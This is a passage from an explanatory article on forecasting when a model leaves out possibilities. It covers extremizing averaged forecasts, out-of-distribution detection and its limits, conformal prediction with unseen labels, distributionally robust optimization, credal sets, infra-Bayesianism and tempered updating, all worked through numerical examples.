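$$\hat{p} = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}.$$

With $a = 2$, extremizing raises the analysts' 80% to 94.1%. If both analysts had relied on the same clue, however, 80% would have been right and the extremized forecast would have been overconfident.

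*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that extremizing doesn't always help, but that extremizing a certain kind of average slightly is more likely to improve it than to worsen it. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), extremizing is likely to help when even the best-informed forecaster knows much less than the group as a whole. That paper also moves forecasts away from the event's usual frequency instead of from 50%. If it rains on 20% of days, an average forecast of 30% suggests that rain is more likely than usual and should be raised, but the formula above with $a = 2$ would lower it to 16%.

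The argument for extremizing depends on the individual forecasts being calibrated, and they may not be if the forecasters all overlook the same possibility. Suppose neither analyst has considered a change of government, which prevents one in four of the treaties that the countries would otherwise have signed. When both clues point to a treaty, its true probability is 0.75 × 94.1% = 70.6%. The plain average is then 9.4 points too high, and the extremized forecast is 23.5 points too high. In this example, extremizing increases the error once the overlooked cause prevents more than about 7.5% of treaties.

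A record of past forecasts can help here, as it did with the camera. If changes of government have spoiled treaties at a steady rate, an organiser who fits $a$ to earlier results will extremize less, or choose a value below 1, which pulls forecasts back towards 50%.

Language models with similar training tend to rely on the same evidence, so their agreement is a poor reason to extremize, or push the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. Aitchison and colleagues instead keep every combined forecast between 5% and 95%, partly because their scoring rule would give an infinite penalty to a forecast of 100% that turned out wrong.

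## Can a system detect that an input is unfamiliar?

If none of the models in an ensemble has learned about badgers, they may all label a badger as a cat. A more direct safeguard, called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, is to check whether the picture resembles the training data before relying on the label.

### A score and a threshold

A detector usually gives each input a score for how familiar it looks, and flags the input if the score is below a threshold. An engineer can choose the threshold using only familiar inputs, for example so that the detector flags 5% of them. But the engineer can't tell from those inputs how many unfamiliar ones, such as pictures of badgers, the detector will catch, because that depends on the scores the unfamiliar inputs get.

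The simplest score is the classifier's highest softmax probability, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed in 2017. Using it to detect unfamiliar inputs assumes that they leave the classifier undecided between its labels. This assumption failed for the wildlife camera's classifier, which was as confident about a badger (label scores of −6, −8 and −9) as about a cat (4, 2 and 1).

The energy score, which Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, keeps the overall level of the label scores, which softmax discards. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, write it as

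$$E(x) = T \log \sum_k e^{z_k/T},$$

where $z_k$ is the score of label $k$ and $T$ is a temperature. With $T = 1$, the cat gets 4.17 and the badger gets −5.83, so any threshold between them works.

The energy score relies on unfamiliar inputs getting low scores for every label, but a ReLU network can give them high scores because its label scores can grow without limit far from the training data. Suppose the classifier that tells cats from dogs by weight always gives "cat" a score of 0 and gives "dog" a score equal to the weight in kilograms minus 10. The energy score is about 0 for a 4-kilogram cat, 5 for a 15-kilogram dog and 490 for the 500-kilogram cow, so the cow looks the most familiar of the three.

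A distance score would flag the cow as unfamiliar. Before a network scores the labels, it turns the input into a list of numbers called features, and the detector measures how far these are from the features of the nearest training examples. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that distance methods rely on a geometric separation between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The features may lack that separation, because a network can learn to tell cats, dogs and foxes apart without representing the stripes on a badger's face.

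The fourth score comes from a generative model, which is trained to estimate how probable a whole picture is rather than which label fits it. The score relies on the assumption that unfamiliar pictures get a low likelihood, which sounds almost true by definition.

### Unfamiliar pictures with a higher likelihood

It turned out to be false. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained generative models on one collection of images and tested them on another. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood:

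| Training images | Test images | Bits per dimension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | New photographs of the same kind | 3.464 |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | House numbers | 2.389 |
| Clothing | New pictures of clothing | 2.958 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 1.833 |

The model trained on photographs gave pictures of house numbers a higher likelihood than familiar photographs, by about 3,300 bits per picture of 3,072 values. A detector that flagged low likelihoods would therefore flag the photographs first. The same thing happened with three types of generative model, and averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give photographs a higher likelihood.

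Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by how much the pixels vary. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as the photographs, but their pixels stay closer to those averages, where the model's density is highest. The researchers tested this explanation by turning photographs greyer, which moves the pixels towards the middle, and the likelihood rose as predicted. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits. The mathematical argument is only an approximation and covers a restricted type of model, but for that type it predicts the same result however the training turns out.

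Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, add that the most probable inputs needn't be typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, which is about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads. But there are so many sequences with about 600 heads that one of them nearly always occurs, so anyone who saw 1,000 heads should doubt that they came from this coin. Their test therefore flags likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. It worked in several of the difficult cases, though it will miss an unfamiliar picture whose likelihood is ordinary.

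*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) attributes detection failures to the simplicity of some images. It shows that simpler images get higher likelihoods, and corrects the score with an estimate of each image's complexity. The corrected score did about as well as the best detectors of the time, or better. Fang and colleagues also cite a later argument that even tiny errors in a model's estimated densities can make detection fail.

 

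These explanations are compatible, and the catch-all's missing likelihood also contributes to the problem. A detector needs to compare a picture's probability under the familiar source with its probability under an unfamiliar one, but nobody can calculate the second probability. Flagging low likelihoods amounts to assuming that unfamiliar pictures are spread evenly over all possible images, as random noise is, but pictures of house numbers are not. The correction for complexity helps because it provides a more realistic alternative for the comparison.

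### When detection is possible at all

Fang and colleagues ask whether any training method can produce a good detector from familiar examples alone. They call detection learnable if some method approaches the performance of the best possible detector in every situation considered as the number of training examples grows. No method can do this if those situations include every possible mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

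One obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look the same. Suppose the training pictures include cats but no badgers, and both animals can appear as the same blurry grey shape. If badgers make up 25% of the pictures showing that shape, the detector that makes the fewest mistakes accepts all of those pictures, and if badgers make up 75%, it flags them all. The training pictures are the same in both cases, so they can't show which detector is better.

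In symbols, let $R_{\text{in}}(h)$ be the share of familiar inputs that detector $h$ wrongly flags, $R_{\text{out}}(h)$ the share of unfamiliar inputs it wrongly accepts, and $\alpha$ the proportion of inputs that are unfamiliar. Detection is learnable only if, for every $\alpha$,

$$\min_h \big[(1-\alpha)R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha R_{\text{out}}(h)\big] = (1-\alpha)\min_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \min_h R_{\text{out}}(h).$$

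A detector that never flags anything has an $R_{\text{in}}$ of zero, and one that flags everything has an $R_{\text{out}}$ of zero, so the right-hand side is zero. The left-hand side is zero only if a single detector makes neither kind of mistake, which overlap rules out.

Knowing that familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap isn't enough to guarantee that a system can tell them apart, because any finite set of examples is compatible with infinitely many boundaries between them. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that, without further assumptions, detection can remain impossible however complex the detector is.

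Detection becomes possible under stronger conditions, such as when the number of possible inputs is finite, familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, and the network is large enough. The number of possible digital pictures of a given size is finite, but it is about 10⁷³⁹⁸ for the size that Nalisnick and colleagues used, so this guarantee has little practical value. Another condition applies when there are only finitely many possible sources of training data. It requires that, for each source, one detector be nearly the best on familiar inputs and on every possible kind of unfamiliar input at once.

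The most useful condition for detection is a clear gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If every unfamiliar animal differs in weight from every familiar one by more than 5 kg, a detector can accept any weight within 5 kg of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar animal, and it flags fewer familiar ones as training examples accumulate. But someone has to know the size of the gap, and there may be no gap. A 12 kg badger, for example, weighs the same as many dogs. Fang and colleagues conclude that no detector will work everywhere, and they leave open when detection is feasible for inputs that closely resemble familiar ones.

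### Why most flags can be wrong

A good detector can still produce mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 pictures show unfamiliar animals, and a detector catches 95% of those while flagging 20% of the familiar pictures:

| Pictures | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfamiliar | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar | 1,980 | 7,920 | 9,900 |
| Total | 2,075 | 7,925 | 10,000 |

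Only 95 of the 2,075 flags are right, or 4.6%. In general, if a share $u$ of inputs is unfamiliar, and the detector flags a share $t$ of those and a share $f$ of familiar inputs, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{ut}{ut + (1-u)f}.$$

The detector would have to flag only about 1% of familiar pictures for half its flags to be right. If unfamiliar animals made up 25% of the pictures instead of 1%, 61% of the original detector's flags would be right.

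The detector is more useful for ruling out unfamiliar animals than for identifying them. Only 5 of the 7,925 unflagged pictures (0.06%) show unfamiliar animals, compared with 1% of all the pictures.

### Benchmarks and near misses

Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance with AUROC, the chance that a random familiar input gets a higher familiarity score than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes that AUROC doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. When they are rare, a detector with an excellent AUROC can therefore still raise mostly false alarms.

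The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) describes "far" and "near" tests of whether a system can detect unfamiliar inputs. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, far tests use very different images, such as handwritten digits, and near tests use similar photographs of other classes, such as those in CIFAR-100.

*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that OpenMax, an older detector, separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC of 0.905 on handwritten digits and 0.869 on CIFAR-100. Its error rate differed more. At the threshold where it classified 95% of one group correctly, it misclassified 23% of the other group on handwritten digits and 48% on CIFAR-100.

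Papers differ on which group that 95% refers to, but the flags would be unreliable either way. If 1% of pictures came from CIFAR-100, and a detector caught 95% of them but also flagged 48% of familiar pictures, 2% of its flags would be correct. If it instead caught 52% of the CIFAR-100 pictures and flagged 5% of familiar ones, about 10% of its flags would be correct.

Recent methods handle near misses better but haven't solved the problem. *DUO* (2026), which uses image generators called diffusion models, reports an average AUROC of 0.835 on near tests, compared with 0.794 for a rival method. These scores aren't comparable with OpenMax's 0.869 because the sets of images differ. *RankOOD* (2025) reports results for 34 methods, and its own method beat the strongest competitor on near tests by only 0.5% in AUROC when the familiar images came from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

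Near tests are also easy to build badly. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a detector for unfamiliar documents with an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The test treated one class as unfamiliar even though the detector's familiar examples included it. When the researchers left that class out of training, the AUROC on it rose to 0.911. They also confirmed the problem on text, but an audit of 24 standard pairs of image and other datasets found no sign that the usual way of building benchmarks causes it.

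Unfamiliar inputs are harder to define for chatbots, because their training text covers so much. A language model is also a generative model, so its likelihoods can mislead in the same way. A page that repeats one word is easy to predict, so the model assigns it a high likelihood, however strange the page is. Tests that delete the right answer from a list avoid the difficulty of defining unfamiliar inputs, but they test for missing outcomes instead.

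### Detectors tuned on chosen outliers

Engineers can often improve a detector by showing it examples of unfamiliar inputs. Nalisnick and colleagues cite one study in which this reduced confusion between photographs and house numbers. In another study, generative models beat a simple distance method only when the researchers could use known outliers to choose the settings.

The improvement may not carry over to other outliers. Suppose half the familiar animals look grey and half look brown, while the unfamiliar ones are badgers, which are always grey, and beavers, which are always brown. A detector tuned on badgers will rate grey animals as more likely to be unfamiliar. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is 0.75 on badgers, the best that colour allows, but 0.25 on beavers, which is worse than guessing. Tuning it on beavers reverses the two numbers. Fang and colleagues prove more generally that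 no single ranking can be the best for all kinds of unfamiliar input when they overlap with familiar inputs in different places.

Similarly, Hein and colleagues found that training on noise images hardly changed one classifier's confidence on photographs of unfamiliar objects. A detector that catches 95% of one set of outliers may therefore not do as well on the outliers nobody thought to include, which are the ones that matter.

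### Familiar inputs with unlisted outcomes

A detector examines the input, but the omission may be in the list of outcomes. Our traveller's booking could be ordinary in every detail, with the usual airline, route and weather, and the flight could still land in another city. A detector would be correct not to flag the booking. Conversely, a photo of a cat in deep snow may look unfamiliar although "cat" is on the list.

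So even when a detector doesn't flag an input, some probability should be reserved for unlisted possibilities, though less than before. In the earlier example, 25% of the blurry grey pictures show badgers. If a detector flags 60% of the badgers and 10% of each listed animal, 77.5 of every 100 pictures remain unflagged, and 10 of those show badgers. The surprise rate among unflagged pictures is therefore 12.9%, so the owner should lower the classifier's 80% for a cat to 69.7%, instead of the 60% that was right without a detector.

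### What to do after a flag

The simplest response is to abstain, which for the camera means leaving the picture unlabelled. With the detector in the table above, the camera would leave a fifth of all pictures unlabelled, and nearly all of those would be familiar. Abstaining is also harder for a self-driving car, which has to do something even when the road looks strange.

Asking a person takes more effort but adds information the system lacks. The camera's owner can label a flagged picture "badger". They should also check some unflagged pictures to estimate how many badgers the detector misses.

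A system can also try to extend its own model. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that does this for household robots. The process starts when the robot can't reach its goal using its current model, rather than when a detector flags an input, but the steps that follow would suit either case. A language model generates hypotheses about the missing facts, along with the conditions for testing each one. The planner penalizes actions that depend on untested hypotheses, so the robot tends to test them early. If a test fails, the language model generates another hypothesis and the robot plans again.

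In one demonstration, a robot had to defrost food for 40 seconds in a microwave without knowing how much time the increase button added. It guessed 10 seconds per press, pressed the button, saw that the display had risen by only 5, and corrected its model before setting the time. Another robot had to put a remote control with a red button in a cabinet. It picked up a remote from the sofa, saw no red button, and found the right one in another room. Planners that treated their guesses as facts could put the first remote in the cabinet without checking for the button.

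Planners that tested their guesses succeeded more often than those that didn't, both in simulation and in a real home. The home experiment was small, with five tasks and three attempts at each. The researchers repeated failed movements until they worked, so the experiment measured planning, not overall reliability. Tests can also go wrong; for example, a robot mistook a fish burger for a chicken burger.

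The planner labels each hypothesis true, false or unknown. It doesn't assign probabilities, because Xiao and colleagues don't think current models give reliable ones, so it has no estimate of how much else might be missing. It can also identify a missing concept only if the instruction mentions it, and it looks for new facts only when it needs them to complete a plan. A robot that already has a plan for heating a burger won't check whether the wrapper contains metal foil unless someone has told it that this matters.

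## Can predictions be made robust without naming the missing possibilities?

A robot can't test a burger wrapper for metal foil unless it has considered that the wrapper might contain some. Statisticians have several methods that make predictions more robust without naming such possibilities. Most make a prediction less specific, for example by returning several labels or a range of probabilities, so that it often holds even if the model has left something out.

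### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, replaces a single label with a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose the wildlife camera's owner wants a rate of 90% and has 99 labelled pictures that weren't in the training data.

1. For each picture, the owner calculates an error score, such as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave the true label. A cat that got 80% scores 0.20.
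2. The owner sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. Say it is 0.88.
3. For a new picture, the owner returns every label that scores 0.88 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 12%.

A picture that gets 80% for cat, 13.3% for dog and 6.7% for fox therefore gets the set "cat or dog", while one that gets 97% for cat gets "cat" alone. With $n$ calibration cases and an acceptable error rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

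$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

The guarantee requires the calibration pictures and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. If there are no ties, the new picture's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The set contains the picture's true label if the score is among the lowest 90, which has a probability of 90%.

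This argument holds for any classifier. If the classifier is overconfident, its mistakes produce high calibration scores, which raise the threshold and enlarge the sets. The method can therefore account for an omitted cause, such as fog on the lens, as long as that cause was as common during calibration as it is now.

The 90% is an average over all pictures, though. If foxes make up 5% of them, the sets could omit "fox" for every fox picture and still reach 90%. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) warns that rare labels can be "essentially ignored" in this way. The owner could calculate a separate threshold for each label, but with fewer than nine calibration pictures of foxes, "fox" would have to go into every set.

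### When the right label isn't available

Now suppose a tenth of the new pictures show badgers, which the classifier has no label for and which never appeared in calibration. The sets still contain the right label for 90% of the pictures of other animals but never for a badger, so coverage falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

Larger sets can't include the right label for the badger pictures, because "cat", "dog" and "fox" are all wrong. Returning all three labels every time would bring overall coverage back to 90%, but the owner would learn nothing from them. If badgers made up a quarter of the pictures, even all three labels would give only 75% coverage.

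Unseen labels can cause this failure even when the data are exchangeable, because some labels may be too rare to have appeared. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a share $\nu$ of new cases have unseen labels, prediction sets with a target coverage of $1-\alpha$ contain the true label with probability at least $1-\alpha-\nu$ and at most $1-\nu$. In one of the paper's examples, half of the new cases have a label that didn't appear among the first 100, so sets with a target of 90% contain the true label at most 50% of the time.

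### Correcting for a known shift

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the guarantee when the inputs have changed in a known way. They weight each calibration score by how much more common inputs like it have become:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{calibration}}(x)}.$$

If half of 200 calibration pictures were taken at night, but 90% of new pictures are, each night picture gets a weight of 1.8 and each daytime picture a weight of 0.2. This weighting makes the threshold less precise. By a common rule of thumb, the 200 weighted pictures give about as much precision as 122 unweighted ones.

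The researchers tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise that sections of aircraft wing make in moving air. Ordinary 90% intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time on similar data and 82.2% on shifted data. Weighting raised the rate on shifted data to 90.8%. The researchers created the shift themselves, so they could use the exact weights.

The method assumes that the probability of each label given an input is the same as before, and that every new input could have occurred in calibration. A badger breaks one of these assumptions. If it looks like nothing in the calibration pictures, the denominator of $w(x)$ is zero. If it appears as the familiar blurry grey shape, the chance that this shape is a cat has changed.

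### Reacting to misses

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, don't require anyone to know what has changed. Their method widens the sets after a miss and narrows them slightly after a success. If $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\alpha_t$ the rate used to build the set at step $t$, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, then

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

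With a target miss rate of 10% and their step size of $\gamma = 0.005$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.45 percentage points and each success raises it by 0.05, so the changes cancel out when there are nine successes for every miss.

The researchers tested the adaptive method on forecasts of how much share prices would fluctuate. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, ranges built with a fixed $\alpha$ failed badly during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ranges kept their coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside them, near 90% over two-year periods. The researchers displayed four stocks on which the fixed method had clearly failed, but the adaptive method also did well on the other eight they examined. It also did well on county vote totals from the 2020 US presidential election, where the fixed method's coverage dropped as the simulated count moved from one time zone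 to the next.

This is strong evidence that a forecaster can stay calibrated without identifying the cause of a surprise. It also addresses the problem of a changing surprise rate, which made the camera owner's simple correction fail. But the forecaster has to learn the right answer after each prediction, and the sets widen only after the misses begin.

The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. For any sequence of data whatever, the difference between the actual miss rate and the target after $T$ predictions is at most

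$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma T},$$

which is $181/T$ with these settings. That allows an error of 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 1.8 after 10,000. And because it concerns only the average, ranges that included every number on nine days and none on the tenth would satisfy it.

The proof assumes that the widest possible set always contains the truth. This is true for share prices, because the widest range contains every number, but not for the camera. If a quarter of the pictures show badgers, which aren't among the three labels, the misses widen the sets until they include all three, and the sets are still wrong 25% of the time.

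### A placeholder for unseen answers

Xie and colleagues add a catch-all label, which they call the "joker". A set can leave it out only if a test gives enough evidence that the label isn't new. The simplest version of the test uses a number close to the Good–Turing estimate,

$$\frac{f_1 + 1}{n+1},$$

where $f_1$ is the number of labels seen exactly once. For the hospital with 18 one-off types among 200 incidents, it is 19/201, or 9.5%. If the hospital allows 5% of cases to be wrong because the joker was left out, it must include the joker every time.

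A better version also uses what the new case looks like. Suppose a new incident resembles the common types more closely than 14 of the 18 one-off incidents did. Only the other four count, so the number drops to 5/201, or 2.5%, and the hospital can leave out the joker. In tests on photographs of celebrities, this method kept coverage at its 80% target, while standard prediction sets fell short when there were few labelled pictures and unfamiliar faces were common.

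Language models need a placeholder because nobody can list every possible answer, so researchers sample several answers from the model and build a set from those. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) adds the label "Everything Else" for the case where none of the samples is right. The method keeps sampling while another answer seems likely to help. If $t$ samples contain $f_2$ answers that each appeared exactly twice, one more sample is estimated to reduce the total probability of unseen answers by $2f_2/t^2$. On school arithmetic problems, with a coverage target of 95%, "Everything Else" appeared in 16% of the method's sets, compared with 70% and 61% for two earlier methods adapted to use the label.

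The placeholder was needed much more often on harder questions. In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) sampled 50 answers to each question from several models. For one group of factual questions, Qwen3-8B's 50 answers included the right one only 36.7% of the time, so prediction sets without the placeholder had the same coverage, against a target of 90%.

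Azizi then compared ways of deciding when to add a placeholder:

| Rule | Sets with the placeholder | Placeholder was needed when added | Coverage, counting the placeholder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Azizi's detector | 46% | 57% | 92% |
| Good–Turing estimate | 88% | 37% | 99% |
| Calibration step from Noorani and colleagues | 85% | 38% | 99% |

The Good–Turing estimate was barely better than guessing at identifying questions where none of the model's answers was right (AUROC 0.55). It estimates how likely the model is to produce a new answer. A model that gives the same wrong answer 50 times will probably give it again, so the estimate is zero even though the right answer has never appeared.

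### Preparing for the worst nearby distribution

Distributionally robust optimization starts from a decision. It looks for the action $a$ with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution $Q$ within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the data's distribution $\hat{P}$:

$$\min_a \; \max_{Q:\, d(Q,\hat{P}) \le \varepsilon} \; E_Q[\text{loss}(a)].$$

A common choice for $d$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

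Suppose our traveller is flying to a wedding and has to decide how many hours to leave between the scheduled landing and the ceremony. Each hour of waiting costs them $10, and missing the wedding would be as bad as losing $1,000. All 50 of their past flights on this route landed on time.

With a radius of zero, the method reduces to minimizing the average loss in the data, as *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) notes, so the traveller would leave no gap at all. With a radius of $\varepsilon$ hours and a gap of $g$ hours, the worst distribution gives a probability of $\varepsilon/g$ to a delay just longer than the gap. The traveller therefore minimizes $10g + 1000\varepsilon/g$, and the best gap is $10\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ hours:

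| Radius (average extra delay) | Best gap | Worst chance of missing the wedding | Cost of waiting | Worst expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 hours | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| 2.4 minutes | 2 hours | 2% | $20 | $40 |
| 9.6 minutes | 4 hours | 4% | $40 | $80 |
| 38.4 minutes | 8 hours | 8% | $80 | $160 |

A 2% chance of an eight-hour computer failure adds 9.6 minutes to the average delay. A traveller who chose that radius has the protection shown in the table, even if they never considered computer failures. But a 10% chance adds 48 minutes, which none of the rows covers.

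The data can't show which radius is right. If each flight had a 5% chance of a long delay, 50 flights in a row would still have about an 8% chance of including no long delays.

The choice of distance matters too. If the traveller used the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each possible distribution from the data, any distribution with delays would be infinitely far from 50 punctual flights, and no finite radius would cover it. The Wasserstein distance covers delays that haven't happened yet, but only because delays of every length are already on the scale. It doesn't cover a landing in another city, because that can't be measured in hours of delay.

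For image classifiers, one version of distributionally robust optimization limits how much each picture can change. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) shows that the worst expected loss then equals the average loss after an adversary alters every picture as harmfully as the limit allows. Engineers already minimize this loss in adversarial training, which protects the classifier against small changes to the pixels but not against an animal missing from its list of labels.

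### Ranges of probability

A forecaster can also use a range of probabilities instead of choosing one. If a model gives a flight a 90% chance of being on time and the forecaster reserves 30% for possibilities the model leaves out, the overall probability of being on time could be anywhere from 63% to 93%. A credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, can represent this whole range. Because it is convex, it includes every mixture of its members.

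Suppose the traveller also needs a train ticket from the airport. A fixed ticket costs $40, but if the flight is late they will have to buy another for $60. A flexible ticket costs $55.

| Ticket | Expected cost if the chance of being on time is 63% | If it is 78% | If it is 93% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | $62.20 | $53.20 | $44.20 |
| Flexible | $55.00 | $55.00 | $55.00 |

A traveller who settles on the middle of the range, 78%, buys the fixed ticket, while one who wants the lowest cost in the worst case buys the flexible one and pays $10.80 more than necessary if the true chance is 93%. The traveller can't use the range to choose between these attitudes to risk, but can see from it that the choice of ticket depends on whether the chance is above 75%.

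Credal networks apply the same idea to several connected variables. Suppose the chance of bad weather is 20–30%, and the chance of a delay is 50–70% in bad weather and 5–10% in good. The lowest overall chance of a delay is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 14%, and the highest is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 28%. The 5–10% range can account for failures of the check-in computers without anyone naming them, but only if it is wide enough. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes neural networks that output ranges like these for each label. If the labels are cat, dog and fox, however, every distribution within these ranges assigns zero probability to a badger.

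Making probability ranges as wide as possible isn't a solution, because it prevents learning. If the probability of a hypothesis could be anything from 0% to 100%, its odds range from zero to infinity. Evidence multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, which leaves the range unchanged. A person who wants to learn from evidence therefore has to rule out some probabilities beforehand.

### Infra-Bayesianism

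Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel extended credal sets to agents that learn by acting, in a theory called infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the theory is meant to deal with "non-realizability", another name for misspecification.

An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, "every even-numbered coin toss lands heads" is a credal set that allows any pattern on the odd-numbered tosses. An agent can learn this rule and bet successfully on the even-numbered tosses, although the odd-numbered ones may follow a process too complicated for any of its hypotheses to describe.

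If hypothesis $i$ has a probability of $p_i$ and allows the set of distributions $\Theta_i$, the agent chooses the policy $\pi$ that achieves

$$\max_\pi \sum_i p_i \min_{Q \in \Theta_i} E_Q[\text{reward} \mid \pi].$$

Remote disasters need not paralyse such an agent. If a meteor would be equally bad whatever the agent did, it lowers the score of every policy by the same amount and doesn't affect the choice.

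Learning is more complicated with a set of distributions than with a single one. If the agent applied Bayes's rule to every distribution in the set, it might abandon a plan that initially had the best worst case. Kosoy and Appel therefore use infradistributions, which nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* describes as a generalization of credal sets. Infradistributions also record the reward the agent could have expected in situations its observations have since ruled out.

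*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents the theory as a solution to the grain-of-truth problem. The theory greatly weakens the requirement, because the agent needs only a true partial description of the world instead of a complete one. But someone still has to include that description among the agent's hypotheses. If some even-numbered tosses land tails, the rule above is false, and the agent needs a different rule.

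### Learning more slowly

Tempered updating keeps ordinary probabilities and makes them move less in response to evidence. It raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$, called the learning rate, between 0 and 1:

$$P(H \mid \text{data}) \propto P(H)\,P(\text{data} \mid H)^{\eta}.$$

The coin observer who saw 509 heads in 1,000 tosses became more than 99.9% sure that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. With $\eta = 0.1$, they would be only 67% sure, and their forecast for the next toss would be 53.5% instead of 60%. But tempering only delays the mistake, because the observer still gives the fair coin zero probability. The typical lead of heads over tails grows with the square root of the number of tosses, so the observer becomes equally overconfident after about 100 times as many tosses.

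A fixed rate also wastes evidence if the model is right, since $\eta = 0.1$ makes 1,000 tosses count as 100. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen propose learning the rate from the data. They simulated data in which some observations were noisier than others and analysed them with models that assumed equal noise. As the data accumulated, standard updating favoured increasingly complicated models. Their method, SafeBayes, tended to choose small learning rates when standard updating performed poorly, and they call its results on these data "quite encouraging".

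### Are wide predictions safe but useless?

Anyone can achieve perfect coverage by predicting that anything might happen. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) describes a system that came close to doing this. The system used the electrical activity of the uterus to predict whether a birth would be premature. Its prediction sets had a coverage of nearly 90%, but 72.7% of them contained both possible outcomes.

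The sets that gave a single answer are more worrying, because they were right only about 63% of the time. A set with both outcomes can't be wrong, so these sets, which made up 72.7% of the total, account for 72.7 of the 90 percentage points of coverage. The other 17.3 points must come from the 27.3% of sets with a single answer. A doctor who read "90%" as the reliability of a single answer would be badly overconfident. The paper recommends reporting the size of the sets and the accuracy of single answers along with coverage.

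A wide prediction can still help someone make a particular decision. If the flight's chance of being on time were between 80% and 93%, the fixed train ticket would be cheaper throughout the range, so a more precise forecast wouldn't change the choice. A range of 63% to 93% would show the traveller that it may be worth asking the airline about delays before buying a ticket. An "Everything Else" label can likewise prompt someone to look up the answer. These benefits disappear if nearly every prediction carries the same warning.

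### What someone has to decide in advance

| Method | What it takes for granted | What it can't allow for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conformal prediction | New cases are exchangeable with calibration cases | A cause that first appears after calibration, or an unlisted label |
| Weighting | The shift is known, and inputs keep their meaning | Inputs or labels that calibration couldn't have included |
| Adaptive conformal inference | The right answer arrives after each prediction, and the widest set contains it | A surprise that hasn't happened yet, or an unlisted label |
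| Catch-all label | New labels or missing answers are as common as in the calibration data | A rise in how often they occur |
| Distributionally robust optimization | A scale of outcomes, a distance and a radius | Anything beyond the radius or off the scale |
| Credal sets | Limits on each probability | A truth outside the limits |
| Infra-Bayesianism | At least one partial hypothesis is true | A world that none of the hypotheses describes, even in part |
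| Tempered updating | A list of hypotheses and a way to choose the learning rate | A hypothesis that isn't on the list |

A forecaster can check some of these assumptions against past data, such as how often the right answer was missing. The radius and the limits of a credal set are harder to check, because they are largely judgements about what hasn't happened yet. People who underrate surprises will tend to set both too narrowly.
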